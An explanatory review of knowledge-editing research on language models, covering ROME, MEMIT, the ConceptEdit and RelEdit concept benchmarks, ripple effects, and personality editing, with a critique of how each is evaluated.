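# What knowledge editing can and cannot correct in language models, on the evidence of Xiaohan Wang's work

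## Wang's work and how a knowledge edit changes a model

Knowledge editing, which some authors call model editing, changes selected outputs of a trained language model while leaving the rest as they were. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The information about the world that it can reproduce comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights don't change after training ends, so the model's answers can become outdated. An edit attempts to update one answer without training the model again.

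Xiaohan Wang worked on knowledge editing in the ZJUNLP group at Zhejiang University and co-wrote three relevant papers. Wang is first author of *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which introduces what they believe is the first benchmark for editing the meaning of a concept. It appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), with Wang as second author, tries editing on personality traits. *EasyEdit* (Peng Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software toolkit that its fourteen authors, including Xiaohan Wang, presented at the ACL conference in 2024. Ningyu Zhang, who leads the university's group on knowledge graphs and language processing, is corresponding author of the concept and personality papers and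 a co-author of the toolkit. According to the ACL Anthology's author page, several researchers publish under the name Xiaohan Wang, so their publication lists should be kept separate.

### Why edit at all

Wang and colleagues begin with the known problems that models give out misinformation, lack knowledge from after their cutoff date, and can produce toxic text. Retraining could fix these problems but takes too much time and money. Peng Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning and prompting, the two obvious alternatives, have weaknesses too. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted output, can overfit when there are few examples and can make the model lose abilities it had before. An instruction in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but models do not always follow it, and a prompt has limited room. Their example edit, which makes a model answer "Joe Biden" when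 asked for the US president, is now out of date. The aim of editing has hardly changed since. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) still describe it as an efficient way to replace outdated knowledge while the model keeps its other abilities.

The experiments often put a falsehood into the model instead. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false statements, because editing a model towards an answer that already has a high probability proves little. Wang's concept benchmark likewise replaces one concept's definition with another's. This makes sense as measurement, but the scores then measure how well a method overwrites, and only indirectly how well it corrects.

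An edit starts from a pair (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the new answer. Wang and colleagues write the goal as finding the weights θ that maximize P(y | x; θ), the probability of the new answer given the prompt. Nothing in this formula protects the model's other knowledge, so the protection has to come from how a method restricts the change. The four methods in Wang's concept experiments restrict it in quite different ways.

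### Fine-tuning one layer

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes the vector at each word separately. FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning in EasyEdit, freezes everything except one MLP layer. It feeds in the prompt with the new answer and computes the cross-entropy loss, −log P(y | x), which is large when the model gives the answer a low probability. Gradient descent then adjusts that layer's weights until an early-stopping rule ends the training. FT-M mainly restricts where the changes happen, since any weight within the layer can move in whatever direction lowers the loss.

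A related method, FT-L, also limits how far each weight can change, and this limit greatly affects its results. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Peng Wang and colleagues found that FT-L gave the new answer for 56.94% of edits, compared with 92.45% for ROME, although both change the same layer. They base their claim that editing beats fine-tuning on this comparison, but it is weak evidence about FT-M, which reached 100% on three of the four models in the concept benchmark.

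### ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a locate-then-edit method, which means it first looks for the layers thought to hold a fact and then rewrites weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for these layers with a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's name cut the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then put back single internal states from the noise-free run to see which restored the answer. The state at layer 15 and the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at only 1.6.

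On this evidence they treat the second weight matrix of a middle MLP layer as a store of key–value pairs. The vector that enters the matrix is a key and stands for the subject. The vector that comes out is a value and carries what the model associates with that subject. To edit a fact is then to make one key return a new value:

W′ = W + (m − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it.
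- k is the subject's key. ROME puts short random texts in front of the name, reads off the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and takes the average.
- m is the new value. ROME finds it by gradient descent, as the output that would make the model predict the new answer if the layer produced it at that token. A second term in the search penalizes changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".
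- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the store. Nobody has the full list, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row.

The difference m − Wk is the desired value minus the value the layer currently gives. The denominator is a number that makes W′k exactly equal to m. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ appears because ROME chooses, among all matrices that return m for k, the one with the smallest total squared error on the pairs already stored. The whole change is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

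For any other key q, the same formula gives

W′q = Wq + (m − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The edit pushes every other output in the same direction, m − Wk, by an amount that depends on the key. For example, in two dimensions, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that each key returns itself and both directions count equally. The edit should make k = (1, 0) return m = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), the row is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1), at right angles to k, still returns itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8) shares a component of 0.6 with k, so it takes 0.6 of the push and its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), although the edit was not meant to change it. How much damage an edit does in the layer therefore depends on how much the other stored keys overlap with the edited one, with C⁻¹ setting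 how much each direction counts. In a real model, later layers may still absorb a small shift before it reaches the answer.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this overlap by projecting the weight change so that outputs for the preserved knowledge stay the same. It reports an average gain of 36.7% for most locate-then-edit methods. In the small example, this projection could protect (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1) but not both, because the two keys span the plane and any nonzero weight change would alter the output for at least one of them. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more directions for an edit.

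"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and acknowledged two limits. ROME inserts one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

### MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. With so many new pairs an exact fit for each is too much to ask, and MEMIT settles for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the contrast neatly: both methods try to preserve old pairs and memorize new ones, but ROME imposes the new pair as an equality while MEMIT relaxes it to least squares. The change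 to a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys as columns, R holds the gaps between wanted and current values, and C₀ plays the part of C, scaled by a number that sets how heavily old knowledge weighs against new. If C₀ is again the identity, the earlier example comes out like this:

| Key | Before | ROME's rule | MEMIT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
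| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) |

The edited key's output moves only halfway to its target, and the unwanted change to the overlapping key's output is halved. A smaller C₀ would bring the edited key's output closer to its target but change the overlapping key's output more.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact, it computes the hidden state that layer 8 needs for the model to give the new answer. The change to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, the change to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the states after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

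The gain at scale is large. After Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts, the model produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model produced the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### A definition in the prompt

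The last method, PROMPT, changes no weights. Wang and colleagues use it to put the new definition in front of the question. To redefine "military person", they prepend "Definition of military person: someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". This is the simplest form of in-context editing. A related method, IKE, puts edited facts in the context to guide the model. Such methods need no access to the weights, so they also work on closed models such as GPT-4, and deleting the text undoes the edit. However, the text must be included with every question that the edit should affect.

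EasyEdit puts these methods and several others behind one interface. The user supplies a prompt and a target, picks a method and a model, and gets back the edited model with its scores. EasyEdit also supplies default settings, including which layer to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applies ROME at the default layer without causal tracing. Wang and colleagues also kept the default settings. The "locate" step in locate-then-edit may therefore just mean using a preset layer, without a new search for where the model being edited holds the relevant kind of knowledge.

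### What counts as a good edit

Suppose the edit is that Michael Jordan plays baseball, an example from the MEMIT paper. Three scores recur throughout this literature.

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. For example, it should now complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Locality is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, such as that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. The ROME and MEMIT papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". Locality, as Wang and colleagues define it, compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, not with the truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer about Bryant before and after the edit gets full credit. Researchers disagree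 about how a tester should determine the model's answer.

The measured side effects of an edit also depend heavily on which unrelated prompts the tester picks. When Meng, Bau and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning, its accuracy on randomly drawn facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, they tested neighbors, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The damage was mostly to facts closely related to the edit, which random questions seldom test. Wang's concept benchmark draws its locality prompts at random from other concepts, so its scores may overstate how well the methods preserve unrelated knowledge.

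A method can score better on paraphrases but worse on neighboring facts, because both resemble the edited prompt. A change broad enough to cover every rewording of the Jordan question may also alter the answer about Bryant, while one narrow enough to preserve that answer may miss the rewordings. On GPT-J, plain fine-tuning scored 96.6% on paraphrases and 10.3% on neighbors. With a cap on the weight changes, it scored 47.9% and 78.6%. Both versions scored above 99% on the edited prompt itself, so reliability alone would not have distinguished them.

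Methods that leave the original weights unchanged involve the same trade-off. On LLaMA-2, Peng Wang and colleagues measured near-perfect reliability and generalization for IKE but a locality of only 69.19%, since the added text can sway answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate codebook of replacement states, had perfect locality but a generalization of only 0.43%.

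ROME did well on both counts in the GPT-J test, scoring 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbors, compared with the unedited model's 83.0% on neighbors. This is probably because it takes its key from the subject's name. Every rewording of the question contains Jordan's name and so produces much the same key, while Bryant's name produces a different one. This works for a fact tied to one name but suits a redefined concept less well, because the edit should also apply to the concept's members, whose names have their own keys.

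## Editing the meaning of a concept

If an edit redefines "military person" to mean a jockey, generals should leave the category and jockeys should join it. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, ConceptEdit, to test whether editing methods remove the old members. Their 2024 results cover four models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to the much larger models now in use. *CONCEPTEDIT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for an unrelated method of correcting commonsense knowledge.

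### How ConceptEdit works

The concepts come from DBpedia, a public database that sorts things into a tree of classes. Wang and colleagues started with 783 classes and dropped those without listed instances. This left 452 concepts with 8,767 instances, grouped under 22 top-level classes, or superclasses. DBpedia lacks definitions, so they took these from Wikidata, another public database, and checked them by hand. The definitions average about 13 tokens, longer than the name or place that a typical fact edit inserts.

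The "intra" setting replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept under the same superclass, and the "inter" setting uses the definition of a concept under a different superclass. For example, military person gets the definition of jockey in the intra setting and that of settlement, "place of any size, in which people live", in the inter setting. Concepts that share a superclass can be only loosely related, as military person and jockey are both under "species" because DBpedia classifies people as animals. Wang and colleagues score the model after each edit and then reset it, so the results don't measure any damage that builds up over successive edits.

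Three of the five scores are reliability, generalization and locality. The reliability prompt is "The definition of military person is", and the generalization prompts are twenty rewordings of it by GPT-4, such as "To put it simply, military person refers to". The locality prompt is "The definition of bacteria is".

Instance Change, a new metric, measures whether an edit changes the model's answers about which members belong to a concept. ConceptEdit lists twenty members for military person, including Earle Wheeler, a US general. After two solved examples, the model is asked "Whether Earle Wheeler belongs to category military person?" The score is 1 if the edit switches the answer from yes to no, 0 if the answer stays the same, and -1 if it switches from no to yes. Wang and colleagues first filter out members that the model does not recognize. The filter is needed because the list for military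 person also contains a regiment and a civil war. If no listed member passes, the model supplies one. All the published scores are multiples of 1/452, which suggests that each edit is tested on a single member.

Concept Consistency, also a new measure, scores a definition that the model writes freely. GPT-4 gives the definition 1 if it is closer to the new definition, −1 if it is closer to the original and 0 if it is close to neither. A graduate student judged 50 of these texts and disagreed with GPT-4 on three, but never on whether a text matched the new definition.

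### What the edits changed

These are the intra scores for the three larger models, in percent:

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.76 | 57.86 | 19.25 |
| | ROME | 99.20 | 83.01 | 70.14 | 14.16 |
| | MEMIT | 99.83 | 59.84 | 94.20 | 13.05 |
| | PROMPT | 88.41 | 86.42 | 69.10 | −18.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 |
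| | ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 |
| | MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 |
| | PROMPT | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 76.16 | 95.83 | 0.0 |
| | ROME | 96.47 | 76.11 | 93.99 | 10.62 |
| | MEMIT | 95.24 | 78.42 | 91.97 | 16.81 |
| | PROMPT | 90.22 | 88.65 | 81.31 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning on Mistral-7B gives the starkest result. Average reliability was 100, so every edit succeeded, and the model must have predicted every word of the jockey definition. But Instance Change was 0.0, so the 452 edits produced no net change in the answers about members. Wang and colleagues do not publish the answer for Wheeler, but a model edited this way almost certainly still classes the general as a military person.

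On GPT-J, the four methods rank in exactly opposite orders on generalization and locality. Fine-tuning carried the new definition over to the rewordings best but disturbed other concepts most, while MEMIT did the reverse. The negative score for PROMPT on GPT-J arose because the model sometimes answered no before the edit, even about the member it had supplied itself, and then switched to yes.

A model can write out a concept's new definition and still classify members by the old one. On LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning produced the best free-form definitions, of which GPT-4 judged 366 closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the original. But fine-tuning changed a net three of the 452 answers about members, while ROME and MEMIT changed about a third.

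The 71 failures occurred despite a reliability of 100. The reliability test supplies the correct earlier words at each step, so it misses definitions that drift when the model continues from its own words. In one published failure, the new definition was of a minor planet, but the model described a 1945 film. Concept Consistency was higher in the intra setting than in the inter setting, a difference that hardly appears in the other scores.

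### Distorted or untouched

Wang and colleagues give accounts of how editing a concept affects its members that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract they warn that editing can "distort the related instantial knowledge", meaning what the model knows about the members. In the conclusion they write that editing has "a very limited impact on the underlying instances" and call for stronger techniques. A changed answer about Wheeler would count as damage on the first account and success on the second.

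Instance Change follows the second account. It treats every switch from yes to no as desirable, so a higher score is better. That is right for Wheeler, who was not a jockey, but would be wrong for many real corrections. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto left the category and Mars stayed, yet a model that stopped classifying both as planets would get the highest score. ConceptEdit mostly avoids this problem because it substitutes the definition of a different concept, which few of the old members are likely to meet.

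The score also doesn't distinguish a model that has adopted the new meaning from one that has only lost the old one. A model that answered no to every question after the edit would score 100. There is some reason to suspect that ROME and MEMIT only disrupt the old meaning, because both attach the edit to the concept's name. That name also appears in the question about Wheeler, so the edit may change the answer without involving the model's concept of a jockey. This can't fully explain the results, since fine-tuning changed the most answers on GPT-J.

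ConceptEdit has no questions about jockeys, which would help to settle the matter. Later work has sometimes dropped even the question about old members. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reused ConceptEdit for thousands of successive edits, but its main results leave out Instance Change.

### Ripple effects

Research on single facts had already raised the matter of consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effects" for the related changes that should follow from an edit. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in may change too, and so may his country of residence. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince a new sibling:

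- Logical generalization: the new sibling should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the new sibling's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should change as well.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should remain a sibling.
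- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66%. A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Filtering edits and questions in this way makes scores harder to compare, because the number of edits scored can vary. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RippleEdits to 100 edits, but its scores are based on between 18 and 99 of them, depending on the model and method.

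Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering (with text such as "unknown") in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. An edit can therefore fail to produce the right consequences and still distort what the model knew. Some researchers now define a good edit partly by its consequences. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines generality to include questions that depend logically on the edited fact as well as paraphrases.

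### Whether new members join

In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to concepts. Their benchmark has the same numbers of concepts and instances as ConceptEdit and keeps Instance Change. It adds Portability, which tests whether the edited concept now covers the members of its new definition. After the military person edit, for example, a jockey such as Frankie Dettori should count as a military person. Alignment Belong tests whether the concept now falls under the superclass that goes with its new definition. Alignment Compare, used only in the inter setting, tests whether the edited concept now shares a superclass with the concept whose definition it took. Instance Locality checks that answers about unrelated members stay the same.

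Niu and colleagues also propose an editing method, MICE, which leaves the weights alone and keeps the edited definitions in a memory outside the model. When a question arrives, the model picks out the concepts in it and states what it takes each one to mean. MICE corrects any statement that contradicts the memory and adds the corrected definitions to the question. On LLaMA-2-7B in the intra setting, the results were:

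| Method | Reliability | Instance Change | Portability | Alignment Belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.66 | 40.71 | 19.47 | 65.27 |
| MEMIT | 96.86 | 34.07 | 25.66 | 64.82 |
| PROMPT | 89.35 | 6.86 | 38.50 | 84.51 |
| MICE | 92.32 | 18.32 | 45.58 | 86.74 |

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new definition almost perfectly and stopped accepting two in five of the concept's old members, but it accepted fewer than one in five of the new ones. Much of the change measured by Instance Change therefore probably came from losing the old meaning. PROMPT and MICE did better on most of the relational measures. In the inter setting, they scored 93.36 and 94.45 on Alignment Compare, compared with 32.30 for ROME.

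Part of that lead may come from a bias towards answering yes. The desired answer is yes for Portability and both alignment scores, but no for Instance Change, so a model that always answered yes would score 100 on the first three and 0 on the last. GPT2-XL came close after editing with MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes. It scored 98.23 on Portability and 0.22 on Instance Change. The bias is an inference from the scores, not a finding by Niu and colleagues.

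The sum of Instance Change and Portability is a rough check on whether a model has adopted the new definition. A model that fully adopted it would total 200, and one that kept strictly to the old definition would total 0. A model that answers yes at some fixed rate, whichever member the question names, would total about 100, because whatever it gains on one score it loses on the other. On GPT2-XL in the intra setting, every method except MICE totals between 97 and 100, about what a fixed rate of yes answers would produce. MICE reaches 115 on both GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and 102 on Mistral-7B. On LLaMA-2-7B, every method left the members sorted more by the old definition than by the new one. Even MICE totals only 64 on that model, with ROME at 60 and PROMPT at 45.

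Niu and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and PROMPT and concluded that methods with strong instance scores also tend to produce better definitions. Wang and colleagues found a clear counterexample in fine-tuning, which produced the best definitions on LLaMA-2-7B but almost no change in members. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues gave MEMIT extra edits that named the new concept and some of its members. Both instance scores rose, most of all in the inter setting. But editing members separately gives up part of the appeal of editing a concept, which was that one edit would update many members at once.

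### Where the model holds a concept

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap between definitions and members comes from where the model processes each. They ran causal tracing, the procedure behind ROME, on LLaMA-2-7B. For prompts about a member, the MLPs mattered most early and attention mattered most late, while for prompts about a definition, both mattered early. When a prompt contained a member and its concept together, the strong attention effects moved to earlier layers. ROME and MEMIT rewrite only MLP weights, so they might change the definition without changing the attention that connects members to it.

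The evidence for this is thin, coming mainly from one concept, "publisher", with similar results in a repeat on "school". The explanation also doesn't account for the differences between methods. Fine-tuning changes an MLP layer just as ROME does, yet on LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuning had an Instance Change score of 0.66 and ROME had 32.74.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give another, more general reason for caution. They tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each with ROME at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had not located the fact. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where a model carries information, which is not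 necessarily where an edit would work best. They tested only facts and warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, so it remains open whether tracing shows where to edit concepts. A direct test would edit the early attention layers and check whether Wheeler leaves the category, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

### What the scores leave out

High locality scores can hide real changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the common tests that compare an edited model's answers with a fixed correct answer. On 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset, an unedited Llama-3-8B agreed in substance with the fixed answers only about 33% of the time. On the questions where it agreed, it matched the exact wording in only 0.5% of cases, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.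 On the questions it got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer's tokens, because the first words of an answer often make the rest easier to predict.

Liu and colleagues then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once and compared the edited model with the original. On a dataset derived from CounterFact, one of the older locality scores fell only slightly, from 89.3 to 87.7. But the most probable next token stayed the same on only 76.8% of the unrelated prompts.

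This criticism applies only partly to ConceptEdit, because its locality score compares the edited model's answers with the original model's. ConceptEdit also makes one edit at a time, which should do less damage than a batch of 2,000. But the score records only whether the answers match, so it misses any shift in probabilities that leaves the top answer unchanged.

ConceptEdit is also limited to concrete concepts, and Wang and colleagues leave abstract ones, such as rules and emotions, to later research. Niu and colleagues exclude concepts with several meanings, because existing methods would overwrite the original meaning. Extending Instance Change to abstract concepts would take more than new data, because the measure relies on questions about named members of a concept, such as Earle Wheeler, and an emotion such as envy has none.

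## Editing a personality trait or other disposition

A disposition is a tendency that shows across many answers, such as a personality trait or a habit of refusing dangerous requests. It is harder to edit than a fact because no single string of words is the right output. When the US presidency changes hands, an editor can supply the new name and a tester can check for it. But a model can express anxiety about a rock band in many ways, and one anxious remark doesn't show that it has an anxious personality. The editor can only supply examples of the tendency, and the tester has to judge freely written text.

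### How PersonalityEdit works

Mao and colleagues built the PersonalityEdit benchmark on the idea that people's opinions reveal their personalities. When they asked the unedited GPT-J for its opinion of Coldplay, one answer was "I think they're alright, I like their music, but I don't like their songs". Another was written in the voice of a "huge Coldplay fan". An edit towards neuroticism should instead produce something like "Sometimes the popularity and hype around Coldplay make me feel a little overwhelmed".

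Mao and colleagues used three traits from the Big Five, a standard scheme in psychology: neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood), extraversion and agreeableness. They left out conscientiousness because texts written for the other traits often scored as conscientious too, and openness because it overlapped with agreeableness. GPT-4 then wrote opinions on 2,000 well-known topics while acting out a narrower facet of each trait, such as depression for neuroticism. This produced 18,000 texts, nine per topic.

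The main evaluation tool is a classifier that Mao and colleagues trained on these texts. It identified the correct trait in 97.75% of the held-out texts. This accuracy is weaker evidence of how well it classifies an edited model's output, because GPT-4 wrote all the test texts to express a particular trait. The classifier also assigns one of the three traits to every text, even one that shows none of them.

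### What the edits achieved

Two of the four methods, PROMPT and IKE, work through the prompt, and IKE adds worked examples to it. The other two, MEND and SERAC, need training first, and both come from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For a single input, this gradient is the product of one column vector and one row vector, like a ROME update, so a second network can turn the two vectors into a more targeted weight change. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its edits in a memory. A classifier checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if it does, a separate small model answers.

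SERAC's small model struggled to write complete sentences. For the other three methods, the results on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, were:

| Method | Trait accuracy (%) | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 29.82 | 0.79 |
| PROMPT | 68.50 | 23.83 |
| IKE | 72.00 | 14.11 |

MEND scored 29.82%, no better than chance. An edit with no effect would score about 33% if the target traits were evenly spread and unrelated to the model's original leanings. The benchmark's nine texts per topic suggest an even spread, although Mao and colleagues don't report the mix of target traits in the test. MEND's score also overstates its performance, because they had already removed its incoherent outputs.

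Drawdown measures how much an edit shifts the model's probabilities on other topics, with 0 meaning no shift. PROMPT and IKE, which add text to the prompt, appear to cause large shifts, but only when that text accompanies unrelated questions. To leave the text out of those questions, the software would have to recognize them, as SERAC's classifier does.

### Why the likelihood scores misled

MEND and SERAC did better than the prompting methods on an older score called edit success. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues had designed it, along with drawdown, for edits to a model's sentiment about a topic. In PersonalityEdit the formula is

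ES = σ(a − b) × min(1, exp(a − a₀))

- a is the edited model's average log-probability per token for a prewritten text with the target trait.
- b is the same average for a text with a different trait.
- a₀ is the original model's average for the first text.
- σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a is −2, b is −5 and a₀ is −2.5. The first factor is σ(3), or 0.95, and the second is 1, so the edit scores 0.95. The model generates no text in this test, because the tester supplies GPT-4's text, much as in ConceptEdit's reliability test. An average log-probability of −2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% per token, so some third, garbled text could still be more probable when the model generates its own. MEND and SERAC also train on losses of this kind, so their training improves the score directly. Mao and colleagues conclude that such scores are not reliable for edits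 meant to change generated text.

Scores for generated text have weaknesses too. After edits towards neuroticism, the models kept using stock phrases, as in "Matisse's artwork is just so... basic", which sounds more bored than anxious. Mao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well each text fitted the target trait, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 tended to give a 3 even where human raters gave a 1 or a 5.

### One topic at a time

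Each edit in PersonalityEdit targets one topic and one trait. A perfect edit would, for example, make the model sound anxious about Coldplay without changing its answers about anything else. This is closer to changing an opinion than a personality. Drawdown penalizes any change on other topics, so a general change of character would count against the method. Some of PROMPT's drawdown of 23.83 may be the trait appearing on other topics, as a trait should, but the score doesn't distinguish this from ordinary damage to the model's answers.

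In *Editing Personality for LLMs*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mao (2024) acknowledges that existing methods struggle even in this simple setting. Performance also fell as the models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Mao suggests that larger models may be more consistent in their original personality.

### When the prompt and the edit disagree

Two papers from 2025, neither with Xiaohan Wang among its authors, aim for a tendency that holds across topics. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognize which trait a model was expressing. They then used these classifiers to push the model towards another trait as it wrote each token. If h is the hidden state at a layer, the push is

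Δ = (s − b − w·h) w / ‖w‖²

where w and b are the classifier's weights and bias for the target trait, and s is the score that corresponds to the desired probability. This is the shortest step that brings the classifier's score to s. The model's weights stay the same.

In their test, the prompt asks for one personality trait and the edit targets another. On the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, their method produced the edit's trait in an average of 44.33% of cases, compared with 32.66% for IKE and 30.28% for MEND. MEND's results on LLaMA-2-7B-chat varied sharply with the target trait. It succeeded in 96.97% and 93.94% of cases in the two sets where the target was extraversion, and in none of the others. Its average was 31.82%, close to the 33.3% that a model would average if it wrote extraverted text whatever the target.

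Ju and colleagues' own method also works much better in one direction than the other. On the base LLaMA 3.1 model, it turned agreeable answers neurotic 48.57% of the time but neurotic answers agreeable only 3.13% of the time. The distance between the two traits in the model's middle layers, which they give as the reason this pair is difficult, can't explain the gap because it is the same in both directions. The side effects were small. LLaMA-2-7B-chat's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 46.5%, while MEND lowered it to about 40%. On LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, each response took roughly three times as long.

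### Twelve edits to the word "I"

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, went back to changing weights. Their method, PALETTE, uses a variant of ROME and treats statements about oneself as facts. One edit uses a question about whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments are more persuasive. The answer begins "I usually feel more persuaded by", and the edit makes "factual" the next word. The subject of the edit is the word "I", whereas the subject of a factual edit would be a name such as "France". Because personality is diffuse, Hwang and colleagues make twelve such edits per trait, drawing on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which is used to sort people on four two-way scales.

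They tested the edited models on replies to everyday remarks, so success required the trait to carry over to quite different text. GPT-4o judged how strongly the replies expressed it. For "thinking", as opposed to "feeling", the rates in percent were:

| Setting | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Prompt | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.0 | 43.9 |
| Twelve edits | 62.0 | 44.4 |
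| Edits and prompt | 66.5 | 59.1 |

Twelve edits matched fine-tuning on at least 10,000 examples, but this was for the trait on which editing helped Qwen most. On Mistral-7B, prompting alone beat editing alone for all eight traits. Combining the two always did best, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

It's also unclear whether the edits change how the model represents itself, as Hwang and colleagues believe they do. ROME attaches an edit to a word's vector, and the "I" in a user's message may have a similar vector to the "I" in the model's answer, so the edit may also affect how the model represents the user. In their published example, a user describes a good day at work. The unedited model replies "You're doing great!", while the model edited towards thinking replies "You have an interesting perspective". The replies are otherwise similar.

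Hwang and colleagues report that the edits also hold up when a prompt asks for the opposite trait, but their measure of robustness is odd because it rewards neutrality more than a stable personality. It is 1/|p − 0.5|, where p is the rate at which the model expresses the trait the prompt asks for. A model that mostly resisted the prompt, with p at 0.1, would score 2.5, while one that went along with it almost half the time, with p at 0.45, would score 20.

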